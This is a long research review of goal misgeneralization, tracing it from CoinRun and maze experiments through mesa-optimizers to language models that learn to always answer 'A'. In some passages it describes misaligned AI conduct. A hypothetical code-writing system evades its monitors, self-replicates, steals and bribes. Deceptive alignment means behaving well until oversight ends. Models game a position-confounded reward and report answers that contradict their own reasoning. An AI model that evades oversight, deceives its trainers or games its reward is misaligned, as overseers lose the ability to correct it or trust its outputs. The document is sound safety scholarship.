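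They also ran two experiments that help answer the objection. The CoinRun agent has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and an actor, which chooses the next move. The two share most of one neural network. During training, the critic's estimates guide how the actor changes. But jbkjr and Langosco (2021) explain in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* that the actor does not use those estimates directly to choose its moves, so it can learn to move towards things other than those the critic rates highly.

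In the first experiment, Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

In the second experiment, the agent could pass through the end wall. The coin had always been beside this wall in training, so an agent whose goal was the coin, and which expected to find it there, should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was at the wall, before it passed through. So the actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall.

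The wall experiment counts against the belief that the coin is beside the wall. The false-belief reading could still hold if the agent believes the coin is always further to the right. But the agent has no memory and chooses each move from the current picture alone, and it keeps running even when that picture shows where the coin is. If it still believes then that the coin is further right, this belief leads to the same moves as the goal of running right, so we can't tell the two apart in this game.

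The critic's output is a prediction of reward, so a high estimate beside a wall with no coin is a false belief in a fairly literal sense. If engineers replaced the critic after training with one that was always right, the agent would still run past the coin, because the actor does not use the critic's output to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues similarly conclude that a mismatch of this kind could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true values. The actor's own layers may contain other mistakes about the game, which a perfect critic would not correct.

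The agent may also fail to recognize the coin. In conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrated a capability failure by changing the image's contrast, which corrupted what the agent saw. Moving the coin does not corrupt the image, but a network may learn to detect coins only in their usual surroundings.

jbkjr and Langosco found some signs of this with a published set of tools for examining a CoinRun agent. On ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the critic's estimate, and one feature inside the network clearly responded to coins. When the researchers moved the coins, the positive effect generally disappeared. Coins now turned up under several features, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called the results for these features somewhat inconclusive.

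Jacob Hilton, who had helped them with the tools, commented that the agent was without doubt best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he thought a moved coin might have less effect on the critic, either because the lower part of the network responded to it less strongly or because the upper part gave that response less weight. He thought both were probably happening. He also pointed out that the model had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels differed more from its training levels than the researchers may have realized.

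A weaker response to the coin in the lower layers is a failure to recognize it, which belongs with false beliefs and missing capabilities, while a lower weight on the coin in the upper layers is closer to a wrong goal. The test on the 950 images cannot distinguish these two explanations, because the critic's estimate would stay the same whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it and gave it no value. CoinRun is therefore strong evidence that the agent behaves as if it had a wrong goal, but weaker evidence about what inside the network causes that behavior.

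### Why watching a system is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this difficulty is general. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching what people do. They described a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy π. In symbols:

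p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases, so it also includes the effects of false beliefs. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to work out the planner and the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, as they say themselves, because one can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Applied to an agent that always runs right, the result allows all of these descriptions:

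- The agent wants the coin, but plans so badly that it always runs right.
- The agent wants to run right and plans well.
- The agent wants nothing and runs right regardless.
- The agent wants to avoid running right, and always chooses the worst move for its purpose.

Watching the agent in more levels would not help an observer decide whether it has wrong beliefs or wrong goals, because both descriptions can predict the same moves in every level. This makes the problem worse than the usual uncertainty about rewards, which observers can reduce by watching a competent agent in more environments.

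Most people would reject the last two descriptions as absurd and look for the simplest of the others. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether preferring simpler descriptions solves the problem. They measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, absurd descriptions are among the simplest. For example, one description gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its program needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little code, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

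These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the description most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify exactly how strong each bias is and when it operates. They supported this with examples but left it as a conjecture. They concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions", for instance about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these cannot come from observation alone.

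The agent-and-device definition contains an assumption of this kind. When Langosco and colleagues tested it on a grid, they assumed that an agent moves towards its goal except for random errors. Their calculation could identify the goal because this assumption ruled out systematic incompetence, such as an agent wanting one square but consistently heading for another.

Mikulik proposed replacing the single idea of robustness with two dimensions, roughly capabilities and alignment, but conceded that there was no obvious way yet to measure either. In the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked why two dimensions would be better than one if nobody can split a policy into a planner and a reward. The commenter who had described the planning robots replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that observed behaviour is not enough to make the split without further assumptions. In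 practice people have more information, and they can often tell whether someone failed through incompetence or because they had different aims. With an AI system, they can also experiment by fine-tuning it (training it further) or changing its prompt.

This is a good reply, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can only watch, whereas an engineer can intervene. But fine-tuning and prompting test different things. If a CoinRun agent learned to fetch moved coins after a little extra training with rewards, it would have had the necessary capability in Shah and colleagues' sense. We would still not know whether it had previously lacked the right goal or the right belief, because the extra training would teach it both that coins can be anywhere and that the reward comes from coins. Langosco and colleagues trained some agents with coins in varying places from the start, so their results do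 not show how quickly an already trained agent would adapt.

A prompt is better suited to the perfect-beliefs test because it can supply information without any reward. Designers could tell a scheduler like Alice's that she now prefers video calls. If it then arranged a call, it had probably been misinformed before. If it showed in conversation that it understood the fact but still booked a restaurant, more facts would be unlikely to help. This still assumes that the system is competent enough to act on what it understands.

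Another reader of Mikulik's note suggested a way to measure capability separately. Researchers would infer a reward from what a system does in new conditions, train a second system until it does equally well by that reward, and count the training steps this takes. A robot stuck against a wall would probably score low, because getting stuck is quick to learn. But the method depends on inferring a reward from behaviour, so it has the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If the inferred reward were "do exactly what the first system did", a robot that thrashed in a complicated but pointless pattern could count as highly capable, because its movements would be hard to copy.

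The line between beliefs and goals depends partly on assumptions, and some cases will stay unclear. It is clearest when engineers build the parts separately. The planning robots, for example, have a reward that someone wrote and a search procedure that people can inspect, so it is easy to tell which of the two has failed. The distinction is also useful in less clear cases, because the two kinds of failure may change differently as systems grow. The commenter thought that capability failures might go away, while alignment failures might get worse.

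### Greater capability in an unchanged environment

Another objection is that systems can have wrong goals, but distributional shift isn't the right category for them. A model might become dangerous because it grows more capable, even if its environment stays the same.

A story from Shah and colleagues can illustrate this, though they call its details quite implausible. A company trains an AI system to propose changes to computer programs, and people click a "merge" button to accept the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the button. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. But the system also reads the Internet, and eventually it understands that it is a neural network and that the people monitoring it would shut it down if it behaved catastrophically. When it is confident that nobody will notice, it gets more clicks by breaking into other computers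 to run copies of itself, stealing billions of dollars and bribing people to click.

The requests for code could be the same throughout. The system behaved well when it knew less, and it could do more harm as its beliefs became more accurate. One would expect the opposite if its beliefs had been at fault.

One can answer that the system's situation was still new. Either it had never had the chance to take over other computers during training, or it had done something similar and its trainers had failed to recognize the harm. Shah and colleagues treat their tree-chopping agent similarly. As it becomes more skilled, it leaves the boards bare, and they count this as a new situation.

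This answer keeps the category but makes it very broad. If a system caused no catastrophe in training, its first catastrophe must happen in circumstances that differ from training in some way, whatever the cause. Similarly, humans have done much of their harm to other species far from where they evolved, but the move explains less of that harm than the skills and aims that humans already had, which also led them to change their surroundings.

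Distributional shift therefore explains some cases better than others. It explains much of the CoinRun agent's failure, because the agent's wrong goal shows only when the coin is moved from where it was in training. It explains much less of the code-writing system's behavior, because that system would keep stealing even if every new request were identical to one from its training.

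## What the work of 2021 and 2022 took from the 2016 paper

Langosco and colleagues released their paper in 2021 and revised it in 2022. In the revised version, they cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only on reward misspecification, which they carefully distinguish from goal misgeneralization. They do not cite it on distributional shift, even though goal misgeneralization occurs under such a shift.

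### How later papers cite it

Langosco and colleagues cite a 2009 book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, and a range of newer studies on distributional shift. They write that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, and that research on out-of-distribution generalization had largely failed to distinguish wrong goals from lost capabilities. The 2016 section would fit that description of the research, though they don't name Amodei and his coauthors.

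Shah and colleagues cite that section by its number. They call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness, and say people have discussed the broader problem under three names: distributional shift, underspecification and spurious correlations. They credit the 2016 paper with describing the broader problem, under the first of those names. Goal misgeneralization is different, they explain, because the system's behaviour stays coherent. They credit other people, including Langosco's group, with the idea that a system can pursue an unintended goal even when its specification is correct.

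They also cite the 2016 paper in their introduction, next to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, for the growing concern that a highly capable AI system might disempower humanity. The paper supports this point only loosely, because Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and their main comment on larger accidents was that the risk was harder to gauge.

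Citations are an imperfect guide to the influence of the 2016 section on shift, because it was largely a review. Someone who needs a source for distributional shift can reasonably cite the older literature instead, whereas the 2016 discussion of side effects had fewer predecessors. For example, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) cited the 2016 paper for side effects and discussed several of its proposed remedies, but cited the 2009 book for distributional shift.

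### The older framing in 2017

Leike and colleagues built a suite of small environments for testing eight safety problems. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. The researchers call a problem one of specification if R and R* differ, and one of robustness if they are the same. Goal misgeneralization would count as a robustness problem by this test, since the reward is correct, but the researchers had no separate category for an agent that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

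Their environment for distributional shift is a grid with a lake of lava. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square on the other side and loses 1 point for each step. In training, the bridge across the lava is always in the same place, but in testing it is one square higher or lower. An agent that has memorized its route walks into the lava. They suggested policies that sense the lava and react, policies that stay well away from it, and better estimates of uncertainty in neural networks.

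This is shift as the 2016 paper described it, where the agent fails because it doesn't allow for a change in its surroundings. The environment also could not have exposed a wrong goal of the kind found later, because the goal square never moves. An agent that had learned to go to that position on the grid would score as well as one that had learned to look for the goal. Langosco's group moved the goal to get their result with the mouse and the cheese.

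Another environment in the suite is closer to later worries. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, but loses none if the supervisor is away. Leike and colleagues were concerned that a capable agent could behave well in tests and differently in deployment, and compared this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. But in this environment the agent earns more reward by taking the shortcut when the supervisor is away, so the researchers classed it as a specification problem.

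### Optimizers that training might find

Langosco and colleagues trace their idea back to informal discussions outside academic publishing. They cite a page on "optimization daemons" that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in March 2016, three months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and an essay that Paul Christiano, one of that paper's authors, wrote in November, five months after it. Someone had therefore already thought of something like a wrong learned goal when the 2016 paper came out, though nothing in the paper suggests that its authors had seen Yudkowsky's page.

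The discussions of daemons grew out of thinking about humans and evolution. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed this idea into a detailed account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They found the word "daemon" potentially misleading and too suggestive of a person, so they replaced it with "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word that they use as the opposite of "meta".

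An optimizer, in their sense, is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it was. Training is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs a search of its own. Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective, which is the one that training uses. If the network always makes the best choice by its own objective, two formulas describe the situation:

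θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The upper formula describes training, which picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective. The lower one describes the network, which picks the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective. Training evaluates the network by its policy, not by O_mesa directly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out this step when it sorted accidents by cause.

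Hubinger and colleagues described mazes in which every door is red. An agent that earns 1 point for reaching a door may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and in these mazes both goals lead to the same behavior. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may go reliably to the red objects. They called such a system pseudo-aligned and wrote that its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not. A footnote adds that the system might also fail to generalize at all. Their paper therefore distinguished a wrong goal from a capability failure two years before the coin experiment was published.

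They also used cleaning robots. The 2016 robot wasted bleach because its designer chose the wrong reward, whereas these robots earn good scores for cleaning but have formed aims of their own. One wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, so when it gets the chance it scatters the dust and sweeps again. Another wants dust in its vacuum cleaner and goes on to vacuum the soil from a potted plant. A third wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and it cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Once it learns that the dirt still exists, it stops behaving as its designers want.

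That last robot is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper's remark about perfect beliefs, because it behaves correctly only while one of its beliefs is false. The cleaning robot may come from the 2016 paper, but the later paper does not cite it as the source, and the example is obvious enough that two groups could have chosen it independently.

### What the 2019 paper cites the 2016 paper for

Hubinger and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for what it means to be robust to distributional shift. They describe a robust system as one that continues to do well on the objective it was optimized for when it leaves its training environment, and they present pseudo-alignment as one way of failing to be robust. They therefore placed wrong goals under the 2016 paper's heading of distributional shift three years before Shah's group did.

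The definition that Hubinger and colleagues attributed to the 2016 paper in 2019 covers only part of what Amodei and colleagues wanted. They also wanted a system to know when it is performing badly, a requirement the 2019 version omits without explanation. It may have seemed less important because the case that most worried Hubinger's group was deceptive alignment, in which a system understands what training rewards and behaves accordingly until it expects that nobody will modify it any more. Such a system may already know when it is performing badly by its designers' standards.

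Distributional shift has a different role in this case as well, because the system looks for it as a sign that training is over. Small differences might be enough to reveal this, such as running for longer than in training or having more memories to draw on. The 2016 paper treated the shift itself as the problem, whereas Hubinger and colleagues write that the underlying problem in this case is the failure to align the system in the first place.

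The two papers also come from different traditions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the 2019 research, the immediate source of the idea of goal misgeneralization. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had listed that institute under "Futurist Community", described its work as more philosophical than their own, and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning.

### From theory to experiments

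Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing one earlier would probably take an artificial setup. It would also have been hard to check whether a system was a mesa-optimizer, because there was no precise general definition of an optimizer and researchers could see little of what went on inside a network.

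Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping the requirement of an internal search. They called a learned goal a "behavioral objective", a term from the 2019 paper that does not specify how the network produces its behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin has the wrong behavioral objective whether or not it plans anything. Shah and colleagues also dropped the requirement. This made the idea testable on ordinary agents but left open whether mesa-optimizers exist.

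The maze with the cheese in a fixed corner implements an idea Evan Hubinger proposed in 2019, and the game of keys and chests comes from a forum post by Matthew Barnett from the same year. Langosco and colleagues also credit their focus on such failures to arguments by Hubinger's group and by Mikulik that these failures could be catastrophic. They make no comparable statement about the 2016 paper.

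They also cite earlier work from outside AI safety. In 2010 Satinder Singh and others compared reward design with evolution and noted that an agent with limited experience or computing power can earn more of the true reward by training on a proxy. Singh and Kareem Amin later studied inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers a reward from behaviour, and separated two reasons why the answer may be uncertain. Some rewards always lead to the same behaviour, as when one is simply double the other, so an observer can never tell them apart. Other rewards would lead to different behaviour in some situation that has not yet come up. The uncertainty about the coin is of this second kind. Both Hubinger's group and Langosco's cite this work.

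### How the failure got its name

Several names were in use before the present one.

| Year | Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Optimization daemon (Yudkowsky) | An optimizer that arises inside another optimization process |
| 2018 | Reward-result gap (Jan Leike and others) | The difference between the reward a system trained on and the one its behaviour appears to optimize |
| 2019 | Pseudo-alignment (Hubinger and colleagues) | A mesa-optimizer whose objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not everywhere |
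| 2020 | Objective robustness failure (Hubinger) | Competent pursuit of the wrong objective in new conditions |
| 2022 | Goal misgeneralization (Shah and colleagues) | The same failure, with no assumption about how the system works inside |

Mikulik's note *2-D Robustness* belongs between the third and fourth rows. He co-wrote the 2019 paper and worked out the note's two dimensions with three of his co-authors, but they found no natural place for the idea in that paper. He concluded that more robustness is not always better. If a system has the wrong objective, its designers might prefer that it become totally confused in a new situation rather than stay competent. In the 2016 section, by contrast, good performance in new conditions is the goal, and confusion is acceptable if the system reports it.

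The first version of the coin paper used the term "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah, who advised the project, proposed "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it in 2022 to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. The word "objective" probably risked this confusion because many people use it for the reward that designers write. They also wanted a name that did not depend on a notion of optimization and that made the connection to out-of-distribution generalization plain. The new name brought the idea closer to the subject of the 2016 section, but its wording came from the general vocabulary of machine learning, not from that paper.

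Shah and colleagues connect the new name to the older ones by distinguishing three objectives, following work by Pedro Ortega and others. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is what they write down, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is reward misspecification, or "outer" misalignment, while a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization, or "inner" misalignment.

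### What the 2016 authors wrote later

Two of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later wrote about competent failures. One of them, Christiano, came to separate benign failures, in which a system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and does badly, from malign ones. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik matched the benign kind to a loss of capabilities and the malign kind to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Benign failures look much like the ones in the 2016 section, so by 2019 Christiano was treating something close to that section's subject as one of two kinds of failure.

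In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues also draw much more on Christiano's other writing than on the paper he co-wrote in 2016. They thank him and cite at least five other works that he wrote or co-wrote. They cite one, the November 2016 essay, when they suggest that a search for the shortest program that solves a task could well find a program that is itself an optimizer. Another, from 2018, is about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be such an optimizer. They take their main scenario for catastrophe from a third, in which society comes to depend on many automated systems and a crisis, such as a war or natural disaster, sets off a cascade of failures from which society cannot recover.

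In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a 2021 call for research proposals, Jacob Steinhardt asked for ways to measure "competent misgeneralization", which he listed among the risks that could get worse as AI systems improve. He cited the first version of the coin paper twice, once on reward models that generalize wrongly and once on policies that do. He raised competent misgeneralization under the heading of robustness on new distributions, so he evidently saw it as part of that wider problem, but he did not cite the 2016 paper.

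In the call, Steinhardt wanted reproducible measurements and ruled out single anecdotes and thought experiments, much as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had sought problems that were ready for experiments. But he objected that most benchmarks for distributional shift test individual classifications, while the largest risks come from failures of "complex, coherent policies". Most of the methods in the 2016 paper's section on distributional shift also deal with individual predictions. On the existing benchmarks, larger models generally did better in new conditions, which suggested that increasing model size alone might reduce ordinary failures without affecting those in which the system still acts competently.

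The other authors contributed mostly through tools and related research. John Schulman helped create the games Langosco's agents played and was lead author of the paper that introduced the algorithm used to train the agents. The 2022 version cites separate work by five of the six 2016 authors, all except Dan Mané. The 2016 authors were therefore important to the experiments, but this is not evidence that their section on distributional shift was important to them.

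### People who worked on both

Amodei and colleagues thanked Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger and Laurent Orseau, among others, for detailed feedback. Krakovna later worked on goal misgeneralization with Shah, and Krueger and Orseau worked on it with Langosco. Steinhardt, one of Amodei's coauthors, gave Shah's group feedback on their paper.

So both groups included people who knew the 2016 paper well. If Langosco's group cited it only for reward misspecification in 2022, it was probably not because they were unaware of the rest. But the overlap does not show that anyone got the idea of goal misgeneralization from the 2016 paper, and two facts make that less likely.

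According to the statement of contributions in the 2022 version, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently had the idea of demonstrating the failure. Krueger joined after the first version was public, and Orseau joined too late to be named on the official conference submission. Krueger proposed the formal definition in terms of agents and devices, and Orseau ran the experiment that tested it. Their contribution is substantial, but it draws on Orseau's work from 2018, and the central idea had already been published.

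Krakovna and Orseau also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A year after commenting on the 2016 paper, they helped design a test for distributional shift that did not account for wrong goals. Their close reading of the 2016 paper had evidently not led them to build the distinction into the test. This is weak evidence, since the suite had only one environment for shift and omitted some problems that were hard to express on a grid.

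These people could have exchanged ideas in conversation, leaving no citation. For instance, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges discussions with Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who in 2017 wrote one of the informal pieces that Langosco's group lists among the forerunners of goal misgeneralization. She may have picked up ideas in those discussions or contributed some. Few people worked on AI safety in those years, so the same names would probably have appeared in both sets of papers even if the 2016 section on shift had never been written.

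## Whether the 2016 remedies work against a wrong goal

Training on several distributions at once has the best record against wrong goals of any remedy in the 2016 section on distributional shift. If designers vary the feature that separates the intended goal from its proxy, pursuing one no longer earns the same reward as pursuing the other, and sometimes very little variation is enough.

### How much variation is enough

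Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin lay at a random spot instead of at the end of the level. When only 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much less likely to run past a displaced coin in the test, and a higher percentage reduced this behaviour further. They counted only runs in which the agent missed the coin and still reached the end, so deaths and stuck agents did not affect this result.

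The coins did not have to be spread over the whole level during training either. Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last 20 per cent, and in the test these agents collected coins from all parts of the level.

Agents trained on mazes needed more variation in their training. Langosco and colleagues placed the goal at random within a region in the upper right corner, and trained each agent with a different region size. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes with fully random goal placement, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to any goal in a small region, so it loses little reward.

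In Monster Gridworld, longer training episodes were enough to prevent the failure. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had often seen a board without monsters, and in the 200-step test they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once no monsters remained, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

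Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how rare variation can be before it stops helping. They built three kinds of maze and changed the share of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent reward. When the proxy was a corner that usually held the cheese, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. Their version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10 per cent. When the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese on it, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

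### Features nobody thought to vary

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what the proxy was because they had put it there. Designers of a real system usually don't know, so they have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment, which Shah and colleagues regard as the core difficulty with varied training. People fail to do this even in image classification, a comparatively simple task. One program built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

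Training on the wrong kind of variation can improve a system's skills without changing its goal. Suppose the delivery robot's company worries about bad weather and trains the robot on the housing estate in rain, snow and darkness. The robot becomes better at reaching front doors in those conditions, but reaching front doors is still its goal. The first CoinRun agents also trained on varied obstacles, but never with the coin moved from its usual place.

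The stress tests that Amodei and colleagues recommended have the same limit. Testing the robot on a steep hill or an icy road would not reveal its goal, but asking it to deliver a single parcel to a back door might.

### Reweighting and error estimates

Importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that will be common in deployment, relies on the covariate shift assumption. CoinRun can satisfy this assumption if each level is treated as the input and the best route through it as the right answer. The coin is worth 10 points in both training and the test, so when it lies in the middle of a level, the best route leads to the middle in both. Only the frequency of such levels differs between training and the test.

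But a level that never occurs in training cannot receive any weight. Suppose the test puts the coin in one of 20 places with equal probability, including its usual place at the end. Every training level then has a weight of 1/20. Multiplying all the scores by 1/20 doesn't change which agent scores best, so weighted training favours the same agents as unweighted training.

The weighted estimate of the agent's error is also too low, as Fang and colleagues' proof implies. An agent that collects every coin in training has no errors to weight, so the estimate is zero.

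Steinhardt and Liang's method of estimating errors without labels has a different problem, because it treats agreement between independent sources of evidence as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the delivery robot chooses an entrance in three separate ways, using its camera, a map and a building plan. If all three procedures learned on the estate to pick the front door, they will also agree at the factory, and the estimated error will be low even if the front door is the wrong choice.

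### Searching for levels where the agent fails

Designers may not have to identify the proxy themselves if the training process can look for situations in which the agent does badly. Christiano had suggested something similar in May 2016, when he proposed training an adversary to find environments that lead an agent to catastrophe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a version based on regret, which is the gap between the best reward anyone could expect on a level and the reward the agent can expect:

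G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy and V is the expected total reward. Ordinary training maximizes average V over a fixed set of levels, while minimax regret training minimizes regret on the worst levels an adversary can choose. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there. The adversary can raise the regret by choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse then has to learn to look for cheese.

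Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization within the space of levels available to the adversary. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of those levels. The proof is short when the agent can see the whole level. In that case, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε on any level, so its average loss is also at most ε.

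If ε is 0.01, the average loss in deployment is therefore at most 0.01, while ordinary training with the same tolerance could allow a loss above 0.45 in the earlier example.

The proof assumes that the designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward is still correct there. The designers no longer have to name the proxy, but they need a simulator that can produce situations where the proxy fails. If the delivery robot's simulator can only build houses with one door, an adversary will never find a level with a parcel for the back door.

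In the experiments, one training method stored levels on which the agent seemed to have high regret and reused them. Another also made small random edits to the stored levels. Both usually increased the share of distinguishing levels in training. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The most successful combination used edits and a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. It was robust in all three kinds of maze even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

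For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible score. The more practical estimate of regret used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, because distinguishing levels have few chests and an agent rarely scores high on them by luck. The estimates were therefore too low, and the method with edits did worse than ordinary training.

Replay also can't help if none of the original training levels are distinguishing levels. The method with edits could still prevent goal misgeneralization in that case if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese.

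### Confidence and disagreement

Better calibration, called for in the 2016 section, is less useful against a wrong goal, because a system can predict the results of its actions accurately and still aim for the wrong result. The delivery robot may estimate a 99 per cent chance of reaching the front door and reach it 99 times in 100, but the company cannot tell from this figure whether the robot should be going there.

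A forecast of the reward would be more useful. If the robot predicted that a delivery would earn nothing, the company could stop it and investigate. But a system learns to forecast reward from the same training record that does not distinguish the two goals. The CoinRun critic, for example, predicted a high reward at the end of the level even when there was no coin.

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many functions that fit the training data, for example in an ensemble of networks, and asking a person when the functions give different outputs. In their flight-booking example, Alice's real preferences and the assistant's mistaken version of them rank a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight differently, so an assistant that considered both versions possible would have a reason to ask her.

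They proposed this without testing it, and noted several difficulties. Keeping many functions takes a lot of computation. If the assistant acts only when all the functions agree, it may be far too cautious, since almost any flight will conflict with some set of preferences that fits two past bookings. If it averages them instead, the result depends heavily on how plausible the designers initially considered each function.

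An ensemble also helps only if its members learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues got the same wrong goal from different random seeds, so the members of an ensemble of their CoinRun agents would probably all run past the coin. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed in whether they chose the gem or the line, so an ensemble of them would often disagree. Disagreement is therefore a poor warning when a network's inductive biases strongly favour the proxy, which is when the network is most likely to learn the wrong goal.

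### Agents that ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help would improve an agent's results in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with coins in random places. When the first agent asked for help during testing, the expert chose its next move. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin at equal rates of asking for help.

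In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which move to make. This always worked better than no help, even when requests were rare. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Asking late only loses points in a game, but a robot that asks late may already have done harm.

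The researchers then ran an anomaly detector on either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it. The detector clearly improved on the first set of methods when it used the internal representation, but barely did when it used the image, possibly because a coin takes up very few pixels.

An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than the agents that asked when uncertain, and about as well as those with anomaly detection. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many come early, before the agent has missed the coin. If so, the benefit comes mostly from the expert's steering and hardly at all from the agent recognizing that something has changed.

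To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Designers normally can't do this because they don't have the deployment conditions in advance. Both controllers did far better than any of the earlier methods. The controller given the screen called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other, given only the agent's internal representation, called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time when a coin was present and 13.4 per cent when there was none. It tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins were.

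Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That may not be true of CoinRun agents in general, because jbkjr and Langosco found a feature in a different agent that responded to coins, at least on ordinary levels. Still, a detector that relies on an agent's own representation can't detect a change that the representation leaves out. Amodei and colleagues' other fallback, a cautious policy, has the same weakness if the agent's own estimate of unfamiliarity triggers it.

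### Language models and the order of training

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment much like CoinRun, but with language models. They turned 1,266 mathematics problems into four-option questions, always put the right answer at A, and trained ten models by reinforcement learning. The reward was correct for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

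One small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) scored about 26 per cent on new questions with the answers shuffled, close to chance, and chose A 99 per cent of the time. A copy trained on shuffled answers scored about 67 per cent. Larger models in the same family kept most of their accuracy, but larger size did not reliably prevent the problem, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters also learned to choose A nearly every time.

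Some of the models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. Another language model, used as a judge, found this mismatch in about 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a check that compared only the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer found it in about 19 per cent. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model chooses an answer, but these models at least had the information they needed, so more accurate mathematics would not have corrected their choices.

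Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps with the answers shuffled. This almost eliminated the mismatch in Qwen2.5-3B, but other models kept part of the habit. Two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic. With so few questions the figure is rough, but it suggests that varied training can correct a model's behaviour on the training task while leaving the wrong habit on other tasks.

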